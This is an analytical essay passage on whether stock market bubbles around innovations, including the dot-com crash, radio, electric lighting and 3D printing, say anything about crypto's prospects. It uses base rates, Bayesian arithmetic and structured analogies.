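Bubbles are normal around important inventions. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu et al., 2018) tested the share prices of the companies behind 51 major innovations from 1825 to 2000 and found bubbles in 73% of cases. Like Quinn and Turner, it counted any rapid rise followed by a fall as a bubble, whether or not the high price was reasonable. The bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, got more publicity at launch, or could create demand for other products, as smartphones did for apps.

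The companies typically sold new shares during the bubble and raised more money in larger bubbles. Their shares beat the market from the start of the bubble to its end, which Sorescu and colleagues took as a sign that the innovations were valuable despite the bubble. People who owned the shares before the boom earned that return, while those who bought at the peak only saw the price fall.

This is a good answer to people who say crypto must be worthless because its price has boomed and crashed. The publisher's summary, INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), begins, "Major innovations lead to bubbles in their industries". But it doesn't follow that a bubble is a sign of a major innovation. Sorescu and colleagues could not have tested that because they studied only major innovations.

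Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch wanted to know why some important technologies have no bubble. In *Bubbles and Crashes* they examined 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970. Radio had a clear boom and bust, while those in television and the telephone were weaker. Insulin had none, although it transformed the care of diabetic children. They concluded that four conditions make a bubble more likely:

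- Nobody knows yet how the technology will make money, or for whom.
- Investors can buy shares in companies that do little else, which Goldfarb and Kirsch call "pure plays".
- The technology makes a good story. Human flight did, but Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic, didn't.
- Many inexperienced investors can get into the market.

They then tried the theory on 30 newer technologies, including the internet. They don't claim that the conditions are necessary or sufficient, and some technologies that seemed likely to have a bubble never did.

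The example of electric lighting suggests that a bubble may have little to do with the technology itself. In April 1879 Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with twelve arc lamps, and his system soon excited people there and in London. In Cleveland, a few wealthy businessmen bought the shares and mostly kept them, and there was no bubble. In London, traders settled their accounts only every two weeks, so they could buy shares they couldn't afford and sell them before paying. Small companies could also list easily. British electrical companies attracted about £7 million in the first five months of 1882. In mid-May, shares in the London Brush company lost £600,000 of their value in three days. Parliament then passed a law that held back the new lighting, and London still lacked electric streetlights well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York already had them.

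Investors in both cities were investing in the same lamps, so the difference came from the stock markets. The London bubble also seems to have delayed the technology, which fits poorly with Carlota Perez's theory that speculation pays for useful networks.

Crypto meets all four conditions unusually well. People still disagree about which uses will make money, and a coin is a purer bet than any share because its buyer isn't also investing in a company's other businesses. "The next internet" is an easy story to tell, and anyone with a phone can buy in. These conditions don't depend on whether blockchains are useful, so crypto would probably have had bubbles either way.

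### The technologies missing from the lists

Goldfarb and Kirsch use racehorses to explain why a study of bubbles has to include innovations that had no bubble. If most winners of the Triple Crown, a series of three American races, ate more oats than vegetables, that wouldn't prove that oats make horses fast, because the horses that finished last may have eaten the same.

Survivorship bias also affects attempts to predict success from a bubble, but here it excludes whole technologies instead of companies. Both studies started from lists of major innovations, which leave out the technologies that failed.

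Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 new technologies succeed, and that 73% of the successes, or 146, have bubbles. To learn anything from a bubble, a forecaster also needs to know how many of the 800 failures have one. If 30% do, that adds 240, so 146 of the 386 technologies with bubbles succeed. Seeing a bubble would then raise the forecaster's estimate of the chance of success from 20% to 38%. But if 73% of the failures also have bubbles, 146 of 730 succeed, and the estimate stays at 20%.

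In general, if *s* is the share of technologies that succeed, *a* the share of successes with bubbles and *f* the share of failures with bubbles, then

chance of success after a bubble = (*s* × *a*) / (*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *f*)

With *s* at 20% and *a* at 73%, the answer depends entirely on *f*:

| Failures that have bubbles | Chance of success after a bubble |
|---|---|
| 10% | 65% |
| 30% | 38% |
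| 73% | 20% |
| 90% | 17% |

Success becomes more likely than not only if fewer than about 18% of failures have bubbles.

Nobody knows what proportion of failed inventions had bubbles. It is probably low, because most of them never had shares that the public could buy. But crypto is easy to trade, and failed inventions that are easy to trade often have bubbles. EOS and ether had both lost more than 90% of their value by December 2018, but EOS then faded while Ethereum stayed busy. An investor could not have told from the two price charts alone which network would last.

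Bitcoin has had several bubbles, but the later ones add very little evidence because they aren't independent of the first. Bitcoin is easy to trade and has no income to anchor its price, which made it prone to all of them. Counting each of its four completed cycles as new evidence, as some of bitcoin's defenders might, would overstate its chance of success. If 30% of failures have bubbles, that chance would rise from 20% to about 90%.

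### How often booms end in crashes

Base rates for prices are more reliable, because stock market records include the booms that people have forgotten. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, searched American records from 1926 to 2014 for industries whose shares had risen by at least 100% in two years and had beaten the market by as much. They found 40 cases. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% within the next two years, and 21 of the 40 crashed. They repeated the exercise for other countries and for larger and smaller rises:

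| Rise over two years | US industries that then crashed | Foreign industries that then crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Any two-year period | 14% | 24% |
| 50% or more | 20% | 36% |
| 100% or more | 53% | 50% |
| 150% or more | 80% | 67% |

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance, and "Bubbles for Fama," by Greenwood and colleagues, partly supports him. After a rise of 100%, the average industry did about as well as the market over the next two years, because the industries that didn't crash gained another 46% on average. Even those that did crash rose for about six more months beforehand, by 30% on average. But a crash was much more likely than usual after such a rise, and some warning signs helped to predict it. Increasingly volatile prices, many companies issuing new shares, and young firms rising faster than old ones were all more common in booms that ended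 badly.

Many of the 21 crashes had nothing to do with a new technology, including those of tobacco companies after 1961, restaurants and hotels after 1972, and coal after 2008. Crashes often follow booms whatever the industry sells, so a forecaster didn't need the dot-com precedent to expect a crash in crypto. Bitcoin had more than quadrupled in the two years before its October 2025 record. Industries with much smaller rises usually crashed, and a single coin is more volatile than an industry.

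A forecast based on past bubbles depends on which cases it uses. William Goetzmann studied 42 national stock markets from 1900 to 2014 and found that after prices had at least doubled within three years, a crash wiped out the gains only 10% of the time, according to PBS NewsHour's *With market bubbles, what goes up doesn't always come down* (2016). But crypto is more like a single industry than a national market, which spreads its risks over many industries.

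Greenwood and colleagues also point out that histories of bubbles usually describe the ones that burst. Histories of technology mostly describe inventions that lasted. Someone who reads both will probably overestimate how often booms crash and how often technologies recover after a crash.

### How often disappointing technologies recover

The research firm Gartner's hype cycle is a curve in which excitement about a new technology peaks, collapses into a "trough of disillusionment", and slowly recovers as people find real uses. Crypto's supporters often cite it during slumps. Gerard traces the curve to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who observed that publicity peaks well before a technology is useful. Fosdick wanted to help people tell the technologies that would last from those that would fail, but Gartner's curve shows only the ones that last. Gerard adds that the trough is the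 worst time to rely on the curve, because nobody has evidence of a recovery then.

In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's old charts and concluded that the typical technology doesn't follow the curve. The Economist's *Free exchange* column extended this work in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle and reach wide use. Others become popular without a slump. Of those that fall into the trough, about six in ten never recover.

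That puts the chance of recovery at about 40%. This is the closest available figure to the one a forecaster needs, because Gartner's charts include technologies that failed, but it is rough. Gartner's analysts judge excitement rather than measure prices, and their choices can be odd. Gerard notes that some technologies vanish from later charts, while the smartphone appeared in 2006 already on its way up, with no earlier peak. Still, 40% is a better starting point than the internet example alone. A forecaster can then adjust it for what people know about crypto, such as the growth of stablecoins and how few people pay for things with bitcoin.

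### Which crash corresponds to March 2000

Someone who accepts the internet as the right precedent still has to line up the dates. The Nasdaq reached its low 31 months after its March 2000 peak and regained the peak after 181 months. Applying those intervals to bitcoin's last three peaks gives very different forecasts:

| Bitcoin peak matched to March 2000 | December 2026 matches | Forecast low | Forecast recovery | Actual low and recovery |
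|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | March 2009 | July 2020 | January 2033 | December 2018 and late 2020 |
| November 2021 | April 2005 | June 2024 | December 2036 | November 2022 and March 2024 |
| October 2025 | May 2001 | May 2028 | November 2040 | Not yet known |

Matching bitcoin's 2017 and 2021 peaks to the Nasdaq's dot-com peak put each recovery about twelve years too late, but it predicted the depth of the falls much better. A fall as deep as the Nasdaq's would have taken bitcoin to about $4,300 after 2017 and $14,900 after 2021, and the actual lows were $3,185 and $15,758. The same fall from the 2025 peak would take it to about $27,900. Only the 2025 match can still come true, but anyone who now calls this the real dot-com crash is choosing it after the others failed. Adjusted for inflation, the Nasdaq did not recover until January 2018, according to *Bubbles and Crashes*. The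 same delay would put bitcoin's recovery in 2043.

The choice of which crypto crash to match with the dot-com crash also determines how much crypto should have achieved by now, so an optimist can always explain a disappointing decade by choosing the latest one. If the matching crash began in 2017, crypto has reached the equivalent of early 2009, when the iPhone was almost two years old and Amazon was earning hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Crypto looks like a disappointment by that standard. If the crash began in 2021, crypto has reached spring 2005, when YouTube was just starting. If it began in 2025, crypto has reached spring 2001, six months after Pets.com closed, and nearly all of its achievements are still ahead.

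Matching by age causes the same problem. Bitcoin began in 2009, but the internet has several possible starting dates. Researchers sent the first message over its forerunner, the ARPANET, in 1969, the web opened to the public in 1991, and Netscape's initial public offering set off the boom in 1995.

| Internet's starting year | Age at the 2000 crash | Bitcoin reaches that age in | Bitcoin's age in 2026 matches the internet in |
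|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 31 years | 2040 | 1986 |
| 1991 | 9 years | 2018 | 2008 |
| 1995 | 5 years | 2014 | 2012 |

If Bitcoin's launch in 2009 corresponds to 1969 in the internet's history, crypto is five years away from its version of the web, and its equivalent of the dot-com crash is due in about 2040. If the launch corresponds to 1995, that crash was in 2014, and crypto should by now be as common as the internet was in 2012, when about a third of the world was online.

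The 1969 date is the hardest to defend, because only researchers could use the network at first, whereas anyone with a computer could run bitcoin within days of its launch. Counting the research years of both technologies would start blockchains in 1991, when Haber and Stornetta published the chain of blocks, and make them as old as the internet was in 2004. It is fairer to count from when the public could use each technology, and by that measure people have adopted crypto more slowly. In 2000, nine years after the web opened, Pew found that about half of American adults were online, and the Harris Poll found 63%. In 2025, sixteen years after bitcoin's launch, 10% had used crypto in any way during the previous year, even though most of its potential users already owned a computer or a smartphone.

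### Using several past cases

Forecasters can make analogies less arbitrary by using more of them. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, proposed this procedure:

1. Experts list past cases that resemble the present one.
2. They rate how similar each case is.
3. They match each case's outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the present case.
4. An administrator turns the lists and ratings into a forecast.

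Because someone else does the last step, an expert can't quietly settle on a favorite case at the end.

Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies by asking experts to predict what the people involved in eight conflicts would decide. Experts without a method were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Those who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time, or 60% if they could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working together didn't make the experts more accurate. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports 45% accuracy for structured analogies but 62% for forecasts based on role-playing the conflict.

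These are real improvements, but the experts in the best group were still wrong four times in ten. Their greater knowledge of those conflicts, rather than the method, may explain part of the improvement. Nobody has shown that the method works as well for technologies, which can take decades to succeed or fail.

To apply the method to crypto, a forecaster needs a question with a deadline, such as whether blockchains will be in wide everyday use by October 2035, ten years after bitcoin's record. The list of cases should include technologies that boomed and faded. Radio is the closest parallel to the internet. Shares in RCA, the leading American radio company, rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. By 1940 more than 80% of American homes had a radio, but RCA's shares did not regain their peak until the 1960s, and by then the company made most of its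 money from television, as *Bubbles and Crashes* recounts.

3D printing, by contrast, never reached most homes, though factories and dentists use it. Few technologies have had as much hype as 3D printing did in 2012, according to IFMA's *The Most Hyped Technology of Every Year From 2000-2018* (2019). Shares in 3D Systems, a leading printer maker, rose from about $10 at the start of 2012 to about $96 in January 2014, and two years later they were below $10 again. Fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen, have boomed and faded twice. Shares in the American maker Plug Power rose about tenfold within five months of going on sale in October 1999, then lost more than 99%. They boomed again in 2020 and crashed after January 2021.

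Suppose an expert rates the cases like this. The ratings are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Past case | Peak | Similarity to crypto, out of 10 | Use ten years after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 2000 | 6 | Wide |
| Radio | 1929 | 4 | Wide |
| Electric lighting in London | 1882 | 3 | Limited |
| 3D printing | 2014 | 5 | Limited |
| Fuel cells | 2000 | 4 | Limited |

People normally use the dot-com comparison by following the most similar case, and an administrator who does the same will forecast wide use. If the administrator instead weights each case by its rating, wide use gets 10 of 22 points, or 45%. An expert who rated the internet 10 would get 54%, and one who rated it 2 would get 33%. This forecast moves much less than one based on the internet alone, and anyone who disagrees with it can point to a particular rating. But the list is still biased toward successes, because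 people remember radio more easily than inventions that went nowhere.

The deadline also matters. Someone who counts ten years from bitcoin's 2013 peak can already check the result, because the period ended in 2023, when 1% of American adults paid for anything with crypto.

The same list supports a gloomier forecast for investors. The Nasdaq and the shares of RCA, 3D Systems and Plug Power were all still far below their peaks ten years later. Bitcoin has regained each of its four earlier peaks within 39 months. Adding those recoveries to the list makes four cases that recovered within ten years and four that didn't, but only if Bitcoin's four crashes count as separate cases.
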